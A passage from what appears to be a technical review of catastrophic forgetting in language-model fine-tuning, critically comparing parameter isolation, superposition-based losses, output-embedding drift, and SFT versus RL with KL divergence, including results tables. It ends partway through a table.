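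EPI's gain over a fixed frozen set also comes from two separate changes, rescaling by layer and updating the set. With LLaMA-3-8B, the fixed set had an average score of 7.68. Rescaling alone raised it to 7.82, updating alone to 7.83, and the two together to 7.98, so nearly half of the improvement needs no updating. In another comparison, ranking unscaled scores across the whole model gave 7.71. This seems to be the same configuration as updating alone, which scored 7.83. If so, the two results differ by 0.12, almost as much as either change adds.

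Updating every 100, 1,000 or 2,000 steps made little difference, giving 7.92, 7.95 and 7.89 respectively. Lin and colleagues' forgetting ratio, whose baseline is unclear, was 7.4% with training in stages by kind of task and 5.1% with a fixed set. EPI lowered it only a little further, to 4.7%.

EPI's formula also does not match its justification. The second-order term requires the curvature of the old task's loss, but EPI squares gradients from the current batch. After 500 steps on a new task, earlier gradients contribute less than 1% of the score. EPI can therefore stop protecting a parameter the model needs for mathematics once the training data no longer includes any mathematics.

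In the two-parameter example, EPI's rule could protect the wrong parameter. At the end of training on A, the gradient of B's loss is (2, −10). Ranking the parameters by squared gradient selects y, but A's curvature shows that x needs protection. Freezing y leaves A's loss at 20.

The timing makes it even more doubtful that EPI protected the first task. EPI begins with nothing frozen and selects its first set of parameters to freeze at step 500. If the mathematics stage used the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set, three passes in batches of 64 would have taken only about 350 steps, so EPI would have selected its first set during the code stage.

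Lin and colleagues have evidence that EPI's score works as a substitute. At three points in training, they added small random changes to a sample of parameters and measured the effect on an old task's loss. The correlation between this effect and EPI's score was between 0.72 and 0.75. So gradients from the current task do identify many parameters that an older task is sensitive to, but only if the two tasks are sensitive to many of the same parameters.

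### Whether different skills occupy separate parameters

All three papers start from the hypothesis that different tasks rely on different subsets of parameters, but their overlap figures support a weaker claim. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the parameters, would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, while pairs of tasks in the EPI paper had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.42. Between 44% and 59% of one task's most important parameters were therefore also among the other's. At the threshold of 0.1 used for CPI-FT and DPI, mathematics, code and logic would form a single group, although those methods use a different measure to select core parameters.

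CPI-FT and DPI measure how far a parameter moves, which is even weaker evidence of where a skill resides. If pretraining has already set a parameter to a good value for mathematics, it may hardly move during mathematics training, yet changing it later could be disastrous for that skill. Ding and colleagues found a similar mismatch in RL, where different tasks mostly changed different neurons but used many of the same ones to produce answers. Wang and colleagues rejected the Fisher information partly because it measures sensitivity instead of actual change, but the second-order term requires a measure of sensitivity.

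In the two-parameter example, suppose pretraining left the parameters at (0, 3). Training on A to the end would move x by 1 and y by 3. The distance rule would freeze y, although A is ten times as sensitive to x as to y. Under plain gradient descent, a short training run reduces this problem because parameters tend to move fastest in steep directions. But AdamW, which all these experiments use, rescales each parameter's step and removes much of that difference in speed.

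Better scores also don't show that curvature is the cause. Lin and colleagues measured gradient conflict as the absolute value of the cosine between gradients when it was negative, and as zero otherwise. In LLaMA-3-8B, conflict averaged 0.36 with mixed training, 0.14 with a fixed frozen set and 0.11 with EPI. Freezing may therefore help by reducing conflict, by keeping updates out of high-curvature directions, or simply by making the parameters change less.

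The most direct evidence on whether tasks use separate weights comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who studied networks much smaller than language models. They trained networks with EWC on pairs of digit-recognition tasks that differed in how the pixels were scrambled, then compared the Fisher values for each task. When the scramblings were similar, the tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the scramblings were very different, the tasks used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both needed the same ten labels. EWC's penalty had pushed the network towards using different weights for the two tasks.

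A simple control for language models would be to freeze a random 1% of the parameters, or the core of an unrelated task. If that control protected mathematics as well as freezing the mathematics core did, the choice of parameters would not matter. Researchers could also reset the mathematics core to its pretrained values and check whether only mathematics performance fell. None of the three isolation papers reports either test. Even a clear result would not show that each parameter belongs to one skill, because a parameter can contribute to many features.

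## Interference between features inside the model

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents internally, such as "this is a digit" or "the writer is asking for help". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next at each token. If training on one task changes these directions, it can worsen performance on another task that relies on the same features.

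### More features than dimensions

In a 7-billion-parameter model, an activation typically holds about 4,000 numbers, so at most about 4,000 directions can be at right angles to one another. A model probably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it fits the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks with five features and two dimensions. When features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

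Suppose feature i has the direction f_i, a vector of length 1, and is present with strength a_i. The activation h is the sum of all the features present, and the model reads one of them by taking an inner product:

$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i \qquad\qquad f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, (f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The last sum is the interference from other features. If feature 1 is absent and feature 2 has a strength of 2, an overlap of 0.1 between them gives a false reading of 0.2 for feature 1. With an overlap of 0.6, the false reading is 1.2.

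Small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. If two features are independent and each is active at one token in a thousand, both are active at only one token in a million.

Nobody can yet check directly how much features interfere with each other in a real language model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the model's true features, which is possible only in toy models.

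### From narrow data to a wrong answer

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, November 2026) uses superposition to explain why SFT damages general abilities. In their account, pretraining data are so varied that any given pair of features is rarely active together. The best arrangement is then to keep all feature directions nearly at right angles. SFT data are much narrower. In school mathematics problems, for example, features for prices, quantities and multi-step arithmetic might often be active together. Chen and colleagues assume this change in how often features occur together and do not measure it.

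Next, they argue that training merges the directions of features that always appear together. Two separate directions each overlap with many other features, while a single merged direction overlaps with fewer and can carry the same information, provided the two features never appear apart. The harm comes later, when a prompt contains only one of them. If f_a and f_b were at right angles and training replaced both with one direction halfway between them, a prompt containing only feature a at strength 1 would produce

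$$\tfrac{1}{2} f_a + \tfrac{1}{2} f_b$$

The model now registers half of feature a, and half of a feature that isn't there.

Chen and colleagues derive the merging from the loss of a toy model that reconstructs its own features, whereas SFT trains a model to predict the next token. The derivation also compares two end states without showing that a short fine-tuning run would move a model from one to the other. The pressure to merge may be weak, because pretraining has already left the two directions almost at right angles, and because the gain from merging depends on how often the other features are active, which is rare on narrow data. The paper does not measure feature overlap before and after fine-tuning.

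The rest of the chain concerns the choice of the next token. The model scores each candidate by taking the inner product of the final activation with that token's output embedding, a vector of parameters. Geometrically, these scores divide the space of activations into regions, one per token, with flat boundaries between them. If the false readings shift the final activation by δh, the lead of the correct token y over a rival k becomes

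$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} - (W_k - W_y) \cdot \delta h$$

where W_y and W_k are the two output embeddings. The answer flips when the push towards the rival exceeds the old lead. If the correct token led by 1.0 and the rival's score rose by exactly the false reading, the error of 0.2 in the earlier example would change nothing, while the error of 1.2 would flip the answer.

This formula is exact if fine-tuning changes only the activation. Chen and colleagues assume that the shift points towards tokens associated with the new task, but the layers in between could change its direction.

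To connect features with parameters, they add another assumption. Each row of real weights responds to many features, so they replace the real weights with "virtual" ones, in which each row responds to exactly one feature. They prove that any layer can be rewritten this way if it is treated as linear. But the proof works for any set of feature directions that spans the space, so it isn't evidence of how the real layer is organised. A training step changes real weights, each of which affects many virtual rows. Some of the criticisms of other methods depend on virtual weights, but the merging argument doesn't.

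### Whether overlap causes forgetting

Two studies of toy models suggest that overlap between features is not enough on its own to cause forgetting. In one of them, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sequence of artificial tasks with known features, using replay throughout. They tracked how strongly the network represented each feature and how much it overlapped with the others. Overlap generally grew during training, but strongly represented features persisted. The features that faded fastest were both weakly represented and heavily overlapped. If language models behave the same way, a skill that fine-tuning has only just added would be easier to lose than one learned in pretraining, which would fit the rapid loss of safety training that Ung and colleagues observed.

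In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) derived which features are at risk in a simple model that learns task A and then task B. A feature that never appears in task B receives no gradient, so it stays unchanged unless weight decay shrinks all the parameters. A feature that both tasks use in the same way also survives. The worst case is a feature that the tasks use in conflicting ways, for example as evidence for a label in one task and against it in the other.

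On this account, forgetting should be worst between related tasks that require different behaviour. That would fit the apparent conflict between two styles of mathematics in Dong and colleagues' mixed training, since both would use most of the same features, but in different ways.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes interference between new and old facts to semantic overlap, and explains how to distinguish this from a lack of capacity. Overlapping representations would concentrate the damage among similar entities, whereas a lack of capacity would cause widespread damage that grew with the number of facts stored.

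### A new loss as a test of the theory

Chen and colleagues tested their theory with a loss function called AEGIS, which is meant to keep the activations on general text within their original boundaries. Before fine-tuning, the original model processes a set of general examples. At each position, the method records the correct token's lead over its rivals, scaled as

$$\rho_{y,k} = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert W_y - W_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert}$$

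where z is a token's score. During fine-tuning, the model pays a penalty if a lead changes by more than a set tolerance or turns negative. Close rivals get a wider tolerance, and a rise shared by all the leads costs nothing. The penalty comes on top of the usual loss on both the new task and the general examples.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 14 tasks, one at a time: eight in language understanding, three in code, and one each in mathematics, logic and following instructions. General ability is the average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks. The ordinary SFT baseline already included replay of a sort, with one general example for every example of the new task. The results for mathematics (GSM8K), code (HumanEval) and dialogue (AlpacaEval) were:

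| Model and new task | New task, ordinary SFT | New task, AEGIS | General, ordinary SFT | General, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, mathematics | 37.5 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Mistral, code | 8.5 | 11.5 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Mistral, dialogue | 46.7 | 48.6 | 42.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 71.4 | 73.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen, code | 22.9 | 27.7 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, dialogue | 52.4 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
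| Gemma, mathematics | 75.5 | 80.1 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemma, code | 28.3 | 33.7 | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemma, dialogue | 56.2 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 |

AEGIS beat ordinary SFT on both the new task and general ability in all 42 combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 1.9 points in general ability. Chen and colleagues give no error margins for individual results and report only that the variance across five runs stayed below 0.03, but 42 gains out of 42 are unlikely to be chance. The tables omit the original models' scores on the 44 benchmarks, so they don't show how much general ability the models lost under SFT or what share of that loss AEGIS prevented.

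Another experiment supports the idea that narrow data are the problem. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral on a mixture of 20,000 examples from sentiment classification, mathematics, code and logic. With ordinary SFT, its general accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 37.3% after training on about as many examples of code alone. The mixture also led to higher general accuracy than any of the other three tasks alone. But these results don't establish whether the narrow data lowered accuracy by merging features.

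They also counted boundary crossings, cases where a rival token overtakes the correct one on general text. In Qwen, AEGIS produced 24% to 33% fewer new crossings than ordinary SFT after training on logical inference, mathematics and code. However, the totals in the same table don't add up. Before training on mathematics, the model had 18.6 million crossings. Ordinary SFT added 2.3 million and reversed 5.7 million, which should leave about 15.1 million, but the table gives 4.4 million. Ordinary SFT also reversed more crossings than it created in all three cases. Most crossings don't change the model's answer, because other tokens may already have outscored the correct one.

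Where the new crossings lead is better evidence for a shift towards the new task. After Mistral learned to answer "yes" or "no" to whether two sentences mean the same thing, more than 10,000 new crossings on general text led to variants of those two words. After code training, many went from one digit to another, including 2,121 from 3 to 4. With AEGIS, there were 27 of these.

Such a shift can also happen without merged features. Training a model to answer "yes" or "no" raises the scores of those words, and the output embeddings alone can carry some of that increase over to unrelated prompts. AEGIS also does not distinguish between merged features, high curvature and other causes. Its gradient passes through every layer, so it penalises any parameter change that disturbs the model's choices on general text.

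### Why freezing and orthogonal updates help only partly

Chen and colleagues use superposition to explain the limits of several existing remedies, including freezing weights. Each weight serves many features, so if a developer freezes everything that seems irrelevant to the new task, the weights left trainable still carry features that other skills need, and training will disturb them. Freezing an old task's core parameters, as in parameter isolation, has the same problem because the old skill also depends on weights outside the core.

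Their results fit this argument. A method that located and froze half of the parameters raised general ability by an average of 0.7 points over ordinary SFT, about two fifths of the gain from AEGIS.

Making the parameter changes for two tasks orthogonal can fail to prevent interference because networks are not linear. Suppose a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a prompt gives it an input of −1 before fine-tuning. Task A changes the neuron's weights by (0.6, 0) and task B changes them by (0, 0.6), so the two changes are orthogonal. If the prompt's activation is (1, 1), each change adds 0.6 to the neuron's input. Either change alone leaves the output at zero, but both together raise the input to 0.2, which makes the output nonzero.

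The number of dimensions in a layer limits how many features can be protected by making gradients orthogonal to them. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, protecting 4,096 independent directions leaves none for learning, and superposition implies that the model has more features than that. This limit applies only if every feature needs complete protection. Methods that allow small overlaps can avoid it, as the model itself does through superposition.

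The experiments hardly test these two arguments. The method used to represent orthogonal parameters was trained without the general examples that the ordinary baseline received, so its lower scores can't be compared fairly with the baseline's. The method used to represent orthogonal gradients works mostly by zeroing the gradients of parameters judged irrelevant, which is closer to freezing those parameters than to making gradients orthogonal.

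Chen and colleagues also argue that replay can't protect rare features. If a feature is active at one token in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tokens of replay for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Dong and colleagues succeeded with tiny amounts of replay, but they wanted to preserve one known skill, school mathematics, and a few hundred examples probably contain most of the features it uses.

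### Tokens that disappear from the training data

A more specific account of interference, with more direct evidence, places much of the damage in the output embeddings. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, published in October 2026, studied what happens to tokens that rarely or never occur in the new data. For a token t with output embedding w_t, the gradient at each position is

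$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\, h$$

where p_t is the probability the model gives to the token, and the bracketed term is 1 if t is the correct token and 0 otherwise. When t is correct, training pulls its embedding towards the activation h. At every other position, training pushes it away slightly. If a token never appears as the correct answer, it gets only pushes, and the model becomes steadily less likely to produce it.

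These gradients are tiny, but AdamW scales them up. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that gradient plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. A constant gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore produces 91% of a full-sized step. With ε raised to 10⁻⁴, the same gradient produces only 0.1% of a full step, while a gradient of 10⁻³ still produces 91%. Raising ε for the output embeddings alone keeps the embeddings of neglected tokens almost unchanged while the others continue to train.

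Han and colleagues trained models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured the rise in loss on English text and code. They tried two interventions. In the five smaller models, they froze the entries of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients. In all seven, they raised ε for the output embeddings:

| Model | Rise in loss | Share removed by freezing | Share removed by raising ε |
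|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.66 | 31.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 51.0% | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.14 | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.36 | 37.0% | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.47 | 33.7% | 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.11 | – | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.10 | – | 65.3% |

A rise of 0.66 means the probability of the correct token roughly halves on average. Neither intervention made these models worse at learning Korean. However, when Han and colleagues ran Pythia-410M with six random seeds instead of three, raising ε removed only 32.7% of the forgetting and learning fell by 7.0%. They left an eighth model, with 160 million parameters, out of the summary because its training collapsed at its best learning rate for Korean.

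The freezing experiment includes a control that the parameter isolation papers lack. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of the network (the layers between the input and output embeddings) removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting, so it mattered which parameters were frozen as well as how many.

Forgetting also occurs outside the output embeddings. When Han and colleagues froze parameters with larger gradients in the body of the model, they removed 26% to 57% of the forgetting, but the models also lost between 1% and 41% of what they would have learned. By contrast, a developer can prevent the forgetting in the output embeddings with almost no loss of learning.

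Experiments with LoRA, which normally freezes the output embeddings, provide further evidence. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss on old text rose by 0.12 with ordinary LoRA and by 2.82 when Han and colleagues also trained the output embeddings. Raising ε removed 91% of the 2.82 increase. The damage was hard to undo after training, however. Subtracting the drift shared by the neglected embeddings reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

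This mechanism might also explain some of AEGIS's success. AEGIS limits changes in the correct token's lead over other tokens throughout the vocabulary, including those that are rare in the new data, so it should reduce the drift that Han and colleagues describe.

### When tasks share a vocabulary

Mathematics and English dialogue have far more tokens in common than English and Korean do. Han and colleagues measured the lack of overlap as the share of tokens in the old text that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, the share was 63% when the new data were Korean, 56% for code and 34% for mathematics. Forgetting followed the same order. In Pythia-410M, the loss rose by 0.66 after training on Korean, 0.08 after code and 0.04 after mathematics.

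Those figures exaggerate the effect of vocabulary, because the Korean run used a higher learning rate. At the same rate, code training raised the loss by 0.32, about half as much as Korean. Raising ε still removed 25% to 68% of the little forgetting that mathematics caused. Some drift is expected, because mathematical text leaves out many ordinary words.

Han and colleagues studied a case closer to dialogue by fine-tuning three models on two instruction datasets, the English Alpaca and its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. They measured forgetting on English, code and mathematics. Raising ε for the output embeddings removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting after training on the Korean instructions, but only 6% to 15% after training on the English ones. With the English data, freezing the feed-forward blocks, which are part of the body, removed 28% to 45%, but the models learned the new data somewhat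 less well. Most of the forgetting therefore happens outside the output embeddings when the new data bring no new vocabulary.

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues fit this conclusion, since multi-stage SFT damaged their small model almost as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. If their LoRA setup left the output embeddings frozen, as is usual, drift in those embeddings can't have caused the damage with LoRA.

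The mechanism also predicts the wrong direction for the largest loss that Dong and colleagues found. Training on mathematics last should neglect conversational vocabulary, and the dialogue score did fall. But conversations with chatbots contain many digits, operators and words such as "total" and "each", so training on dialogue last should leave the vocabulary of school mathematics largely intact. Yet when dialogue came last, the 7-billion-parameter model lost more than a third of its mathematics score.

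## Training on outside answers and on the model's own

SFT usually trains a model on answers written by people or by other models. These answers can use much the same vocabulary as the model's own and still be worded differently. Training then changes the model's wording even on problems it could already solve, and these extra changes may damage other skills.

### Why unlikely tokens push hardest

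At each position in the text, SFT raises the score of the dataset's token with a strength of one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token with a strength equal to its own probability. The upward push is only 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, but 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Text from another writer contains many more of these unlikely tokens than the model's own text does, because the model writes a token with a probability of 0.01 only once in a hundred times.

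Suppose a model writes "so" with probability 0.9 and "thus" with probability 0.1 at some point in a solution. If it trains on its own text, nine examples in ten push "so" up with a strength of 0.1, and one in ten pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. These pushes cancel, so training on the model's unfiltered text has no effect on average. Only selection, such as keeping the correct answers, moves the model in a consistent direction. But if every answer in an outside dataset has "thus", training pushes the same way each time until the model almost always writes "thus", even though the choice makes no difference to the mathematics.

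### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and it depends on which of them comes first. For the model that starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the values in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) are:

| "So" and "thus" after fine-tuning | KL(base ‖ tuned) | KL(tuned ‖ base) |
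|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 |

The first version grows without limit as the tuned model stops producing something the base model often produced. The divergence for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to be larger for tasks with long answers.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (September 2025) proposed that KL divergence explains why RL forgets less than SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with RL, on the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 supplied the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0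 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

A model that learns less usually forgets less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings. They compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six tests of older abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and code. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, and when the new task was mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp drop in those abilities. The trade-off for SFT on chemistry was no better in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

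To find out what determines how much a model forgets, they built a toy task that let them fully train hundreds of small networks. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It has also learned to recognise items of clothing, and forgetting is measured by how much its accuracy on clothing later drops. SFT used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

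Forgetting followed a single curve for both methods when they plotted it against KL(base ‖ tuned), measured on the new task alone. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models the same kind of fit accounted for 71%, which they attribute to noisy estimates of accuracy and KL. Other quantities did worse on the toy task:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
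|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in parameters, unweighted | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted change, which is close to the second-order term in the curvature account, left much of the forgetting unexplained. This is evidence against curvature as a full explanation, at least in this small network, although a crude estimate of curvature may account for part of the gap.

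If KL divergence matters more than the training method, SFT on well-chosen labels should cause as little forgetting as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by taking the base network's own probabilities for each image, removing the wrong digits and rescaling the rest. For example, if the network gave an image 0.6 for 4, 0.2 for 8 and 0.2 for 9, and only 9 was wrong, the labels would be 4 in 75% of cases and 8 in 25%. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They ran this test only on the toy task, because nobody can list every correct solution to a mathematics problem with its probability. They also found that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

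They also tried to find out why RL keeps the divergence small. On the chemistry task, GRPO behaved like a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. RL's advantage therefore probably came from sampling from the current model, since the advantage remained without training on wrong answers.

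### The argument that RL finds the nearest solution

Suppose a base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, a second correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any that is always correct, here log(1/0.4) = 0.92. A dataset that contains only the second answer also teaches the model to always be correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. If the base model had given that answer a probability of 0.001, the divergence would be 6.9.

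A step of RL with a reward of 0 or 1 moves the model towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed. The theorem shows that repeating this step makes the model converge to the nearest always-correct policy it can represent, provided that every step fits its new target exactly or the errors add up to a finite total.

The proof assumes that the set of answers is finite, that the reward is 0 or 1, and that the model can represent a policy that is always correct. It also assumes that the model starts with a nonzero probability on every answer, and that the policies it can represent form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a particularly simple geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy this last condition.

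Sampling also limits what RL can learn in practice. The RL runs drew 64 answers per prompt, so a correct answer with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear for RL to reinforce. The theorem also concerns KL(tuned ‖ base), whereas the best predictor in the experiments was KL(base ‖ tuned). Neither the theorem nor the fitted curve explains why a large change on chemistry questions should damage code, and the paper does not identify a mechanism.

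### Where KL divergence predicts badly

An independent comparison, which first appeared in October 2025, confirms that RL forgets less but finds a weaker link with KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), MMLU (exam questions) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They measured the drop as the average loss on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. SFT used answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

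| Model and method | IFEval, gain and drop | MMLU, gain and drop | Countdown, gain and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 and 27.8 | 11.1 and 38.5 | 25.5 and 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, RL | 18.4 and 3.4 | 14.6 and −0.2 | 60.4 and −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 and 5.6 | 9.4 and 14.6 | 10.4 and 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, RL | 17.0 and 0.2 | 8.4 and 0.2 | 29.2 and −0.3 |

SFT also hurt the model's performance in conversation. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, none after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after RL on Countdown.

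Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(base ‖ tuned) and the drop was 0.52. Squared, that is an R² of about 0.27, far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*. The results for the two smaller models show where the prediction fails. "Own answers" here means SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training began:

| Model and new task | Own answers, KL and drop | Outside answers, KL and drop | RL, KL and drop |
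|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 and 6.9 | 61.1 and 26.2 | 2.6 and 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 and 34.6 | 48.4 and 28.9 | 4.1 and 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 and 25.3 | 1254.7 and 24.2 | 70.6 and −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 and 3.0 | 47.8 and 6.2 | 1.5 and 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 and 14.0 | 9.2 and 11.9 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 and 19.5 | 846.6 and 29.5 | 34.9 and 0.9 |

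RL has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But in four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence forgot less than the other. The overall correlation is a harsh test because it combines tasks, and Countdown has far larger KL values than the rest, whereas *RL's Razor* compared models trained on the same task. This doesn't explain the four reversals, which occur within single tasks. They may partly reflect noise, since each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

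Another result from training on the model's own answers doesn't fit the nearest-solution argument well. According to the proof, a base model's correct answers are samples from the nearest always-correct distribution, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. Yet after MMLU training, it caused more forgetting than SFT on outside answers. One possible reason is that the model fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from, since it had at most five per prompt and trained on each twice.

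Chen and colleagues largely solved the problem by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass. SFT then matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on outside answers, with mild or no forgetting. RL's other features mattered less. Removing its KL penalty changed little except for Llama on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights answers more simply than GRPO, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little.

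### What simulations of SFT and RL assume

SFT lowers KL(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing any answer in the target. RL with a KL penalty lowers KL(model ‖ target), which penalises it for producing answers the target lacks. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model had only one curve to move, RL forgot slightly more, as these penalties might suggest, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve against 0.64 for SFT. When the model had two curves, RL moved one to the new task and left the other nearly intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old curve. RL also began to forget when the new task was further away.

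The results of such simulations depend on the chosen target. In a similar model, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of old behaviour to zero, and that replay restores that weight to exactly the replayed share of the training data. RL preserves old behaviour in this model, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the comparison between SFT and RL therefore depends on the targets as well as on the direction of the KL divergence.

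### Damage to attention-head circuits

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for the difference inside the model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and searched for the attention heads that mattered most to its answers. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers swapped each head's activations for those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, to find which swaps changed the answer.

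The base model's circuit had 297 attention heads, about 52% of all the heads in the model. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of those in the base circuit. After RL, it had about 296 and kept 68%. RL also preserved older abilities better than SFT, even though it led to a larger KL divergence from the base model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence alone may not predict forgetting.

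Chance would produce much of this overlap. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the base circuit, and a random set of 296 would include about 51%. SFT's 52% is barely above chance, while RL's 68% is clearly above it. SFT's result could mean that it severely damaged the circuit, or that the search is noisy. Running the search twice on the same model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

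The experiment is also a weak test of *RL's Razor*, because it measured KL on the older tests instead of the new task. The RL model was trained from the SFT model, so it shows what RL does after SFT has already caused damage, which the next section covers. Because the search used chemistry questions, it found the heads involved in the new task, which may not be the ones that support code or common sense.

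### Tokens where the model is confident and the data disagree

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trace forgetting to particular tokens. They found many positions in SFT data where the model was nearly certain of the next token but the dataset had a different one, which they call "confident conflicts". In the model's own text, low-probability tokens occur mostly where the model is uncertain.

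Their method multiplies the loss on each token by the model's entropy at that position, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$L = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde{H}_t \approx \frac{H_t}{3.0}$$

H is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.098 and the weight is 0.03. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 20, the weight is 1.

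They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with answers from a much larger Qwen model. General ability is the average of MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to:

| Model and method | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy weighting | 69.3 | 80.1 |
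| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 43.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT | 66.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT with a KL penalty | 53.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, entropy weighting | 65.5 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, untrained | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| GLM4-9B, SFT | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| GLM4-9B, SFT with a KL penalty | 36.7 | 70.5 |
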